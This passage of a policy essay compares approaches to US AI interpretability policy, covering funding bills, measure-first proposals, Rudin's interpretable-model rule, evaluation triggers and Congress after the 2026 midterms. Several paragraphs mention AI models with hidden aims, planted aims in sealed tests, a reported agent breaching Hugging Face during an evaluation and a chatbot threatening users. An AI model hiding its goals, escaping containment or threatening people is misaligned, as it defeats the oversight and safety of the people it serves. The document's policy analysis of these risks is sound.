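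Representatives Trahan and Obernolte combined funding with disclosure in their June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A summary from Trahan's office says the center would have written voluntary guidelines on AI security, including interpretability. Large developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

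The best argument for this combination is that a government spends research money better when it knows what developers already do. The Federation's memo partly supports this, saying that making companies disclose how they use interpretability could help identify which of them do too little. However, the June draft asked for risk plans and did not include a specific interpretability requirement like the one Amodei had proposed in 2025. The duties on developers are now in the separate FRONTIER Act, so Congress could pass the disclosure requirements without the research money.

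### Measuring first, or ruling out opaque models

A third group would first fund ways to measure AI systems, then add requirements once a test is good enough. Their main premise, that technology limits what governments can require, comes from Watney. He also complained to Congress that companies choose or invent tests to make their own models look good. He would prefer tests like those the standards agency NIST runs for face recognition, where a public ranking gives companies a reason to improve.

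Watney didn't say when requirements should follow. Seth and Sankarapu come closer to an answer with their voluntary pilot, which governments could build on if outsiders can reproduce the results and otherwise drop. The best argument for waiting is that a requirement written too early rewards companies for token compliance, and companies that have learned to meet it will defend it.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks governments don't need to wait in some areas. Her statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, proposes banning opaque models from decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model. The ban would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions.

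Rudin uses "interpretable model" to mean one that people can follow from the start. Her lab and a group of neurologists developed one called 2HELPS2B, which estimates a critically ill patient's risk of a seizure. A doctor adds up points for certain features of the patient's brain activity and reads the risk from a table. Rudin says no opaque model built from the same data could do better.

She argues that people lose nothing by giving up opaque models when the data fits in a spreadsheet and the outcomes are uncertain. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO, Google and several universities held a contest to explain opaque models that predicted loan defaults. The organisers didn't think an interpretable model could be accurate. Newer algorithms have produced models for the same data that are as accurate as deep learning and fit on an index card.

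Rudin's rule has an advantage over laws that only require explanations, because a regulator can run two models on the same past cases and count their errors. But the rule allows an opaque model when no equally accurate interpretable model exists, and that exception is hard to apply. A lender could have honestly claimed it in 2018, and better algorithms would later have produced such a model. The law would also have to define "equally accurate". If an opaque model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 loan decisions and a simple one makes 102, chance could easily explain the difference.

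The rule would do little for safety claims about chatbots. Rudin accepts that language generation, speech recognition and computer vision benefit from very complex models. She describes an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of typical birds, but offers no equivalent for a language model. A legislature could adopt her rule for bail and loans and still not know what to require of the companies that build the most powerful models.

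### Relying on other safety work

A government could also give interpretability in particular little funding or legal backing. Hendrycks and Hiscott offer a technical reason for doing so, in their doubts about explaining models circuit by circuit. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) shows what such a policy might look like, although it omits interpretability without arguing against it.

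ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for the government to set and enforce safety standards. Developers would have to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release and add safeguards against any they found. Independent examiners would check the results, though the government would do this itself until a private industry of examiners developed. In serious cases, officials could pause or prohibit a model under a fixed procedure.

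The best argument for this approach is that the public needs protection from harm, whether or not anyone understands the model. If good safeguards and behavioural tests are enough, a law that favours interpretability diverts skilled people from working on them. The Federation's memo itself says that a strong safety strategy also needs other kinds of evaluation and ways to control models.

This approach is weakest against hidden aims. Behavioural tests can't rule them out, so the government would have to depend on limits placed around the model, which can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The incident supports the case for better containment at least as much as the case for interpretability.

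### The premises behind the positions

People who expect dangerous systems soon can still disagree about whether to fund interpretability research. Suppose such systems arrive at the end of 2028 and a reliable scan, without new funding, at the end of 2032. A programme that began now and halved the six-year wait would deliver the scan at the end of 2029, a year too late. If the dangerous systems arrived at the end of 2031 instead, the same programme would deliver the scan two years before them. The Federation's memo uses early arrival as a reason to fund the research but doesn't estimate how much time the funding would save.

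This calculation applies to a scan that could rule out hidden aims. Researchers already have probes that detect some known hazards in experiments, so someone with very short timelines might still fund work to make those probes reliable in commercial models.

Advocates also disagree about how much developers will do unless required to. The Federation's memo credits the leading companies with several advances in interpretability research. ARI says the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. Both claims can be true, since a company may publish a discovery voluntarily and still drop a promise that delays a product.

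Each position would change if a different premise proved wrong.

| Position | Premise it depends on | What would change it | Where its supporters might move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund and buy, without mandates (Federation of American Scientists) | Developers will use better methods voluntarily | Developers ignore a proven method because it delays releases | Requiring disclosure, then use of the method |
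| Fund and require disclosure (Trahan and Obernolte's June draft) | A legislature will pass disclosure but little more | Congress becomes willing to regulate more strictly | Access for auditors, or a performance standard |
| Measure first, require later (Watney, Seth and Sankarapu) | There is time to build a good test | Dangerous systems look likely within two years | Rules that work without the test |
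| Require interpretable models for high-stakes decisions now (Rudin) | Simple models are equally accurate, and regulators can check this | Opaque models prove clearly better on spreadsheet data | Public testing of whatever model people use |
| Prefer other safety work (Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts, ARI's policy) | Interpretability won't deliver in time | An internal tool finds many flaws that behavioural tests miss | Funding that tool, then requiring its result |

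The last row is the easiest to test, because a sealed competition could show within a year or two whether any internal tool finds flaws that behavioural tests miss. Predictions about when dangerous systems will arrive take longer to check, so people who disagree about them may still disagree about policy after seeing the competition's results.

### Whether measuring first means waiting indefinitely

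Some critics strongly oppose the plan to measure first. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demanding strong evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to get. Casper has firsthand experience of the measurement problem, having led the 2024 competition to find backdoors in an image network.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why governments shouldn't wait for evidence to accumulate. Companies choose what to reveal. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and a long run without an accident can mislead them. The Challenger space shuttle had nine successful launches before it exploded. Calls for more research can also be a way to delay regulation, as they were for tobacco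 and fossil fuel companies.

Casper and colleagues also criticize a rival proposal for setting milestones too vague for anyone to tell when policymakers had reached them. One milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, which an existing database arguably already provides. The same objection applies to any promise to regulate once tests are "good enough", because unless someone defines that phrase in advance, a company that opposes the rule can always ask for a better test.

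Casper and colleagues base their answer on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement to print nutrition labels. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information and usually cost little.

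Some policy advocates list 15 measures that governments could adopt now. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, report incidents and obtain independent risk assessments. Courts could compare one developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would discourage empty paperwork. Governments would also protect employees who report violations. None of the measures specifically requires interpretability.

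The distinction doesn't work as well for interpretability. A duty to run a named analysis is a process rule by Casper and colleagues' definition, since it governs how developers work, but it can be a far greater burden than extra paperwork because it can tie skilled researchers to an outdated method for years. Their argument is strong for rules that give outsiders information, such as incident reports and access to models, but much weaker for rules that prescribe a technique. Governments can reasonably adopt the first kind of rule now and wait before setting a detection rate.

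A legislature could limit that wait by writing a trigger into the law. A dated trigger would require developers to meet a stated detection rate from, say, January 2030. A test-based trigger would start that requirement one year after any tool found 90 percent of planted aims, with few false alarms, in a sealed test. The law could also combine the two. If no tool had passed by 2030, a fallback would apply until one did. The fallback might require human approval before the most powerful models could act in critical infrastructure.

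| Trigger | A tool passes in early 2028 | No tool passes until early 2033 | Nobody builds the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date: January 2030 | Duty starts in 2030 | Government blocks new models or postpones the duty | Regulators can't judge compliance |
| Test passed, plus one year | Duty starts in 2029 | Duty starts in 2034 | Duty never starts |
| Test passed, plus one year, with a fallback from 2030 | Duty starts in 2029 | Fallback applies from 2030, then the duty from 2034 | Fallback applies from 2030 |

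The test-based trigger alone doesn't resolve the critics' objections. A developer with a promising tool might keep it out of the test, because passing would impose a new duty on the developer. Opponents could also delay the rule by persuading Congress not to pay for the test. The fallback reverses both incentives, since developers would want a tool to pass so that the restrictions could end.

Developers would then want an easy test, so somebody else would have to design and run it. They would also lobby to move the date. A date written into law is safer than one an agency can change, as the airbag rule showed, but even the exhaust limits Congress wrote into law took effect years late. A trigger can't guarantee that the rule takes effect, but legislators who want to delay the rule would have to do so openly.

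### Who gains from each lever

Almost everyone in this debate would benefit from the policy they recommend. The Federation's memo thanks interpretability researchers, whose field would receive the funding it recommends. Rudin designs the kind of model her rule would require, and Bau runs a service that his proposals would fund. Companies that sell audits or interpretability tools would gain customers from a mandate. Government agencies would gain staff and authority from ARI's plan, and developers save money when the government relies on grants and voluntary promises.

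Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the evidence-based policy proposal had company ties that the original article didn't disclose. Readers deserved to know this, but the ties don't show that a high standard of evidence is wrong. Casper and colleagues have an interest too, since they want developers to publish documents that academics who study AI risks would learn a lot from.

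An advocate's stake in a claim is a good reason to check it, but some claims are much easier to check than others. Anyone with the FICO data can test whether a simple model matches an opaque one, whoever designed it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including some $561 billion in extra tax revenue that it expects from faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, so outsiders can do little more than judge whether those assumptions are plausible.

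### Congress after the 2026 midterms

The November elections changed what Congress might pass. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

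Democrats still can't pass a strict law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If every member voted, overriding a veto by President Trump would take at least 31 Republicans in the House, on the current count, and 11 in the Senate.

His administration has opposed binding rules but has still restricted some developers' models. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. In February, the White House called a Utah transparency bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Yet in June the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS's *Toward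 a Federal Framework*. It did so without any general standard for what would make the models safe.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, finds that the strictest state AI proposals failed, while those closer to existing industry practice became law. Legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before passing them, but Illinois kept it. States can therefore pass a requirement that developers let outsiders examine their models, though it is harder to pass than a requirement to publish a safety plan.

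Research money is easier to agree on, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports investment in interpretability. But that money isn't secure either. According to PYMNTS, Trump fired every member of the National Science Foundation's oversight board on the same day that House members introduced a broad AI bill that would give the foundation new grants to award.

Saxena reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary she released on 19 November, state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text still hadn't appeared. Lau and colleagues write that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author,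 Obernolte, hasn't endorsed the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

Other proposals for the new Congress include shutdown powers, a federal testing process led by NIST, and a ban on superintelligent AI. Crowell & Moring doesn't mention interpretability in its descriptions of these bills. A testing law could still create demand for it, depending on what evidence the regulator accepts. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act and of Hassan and Banks's prize competitions will probably have to reintroduce them.
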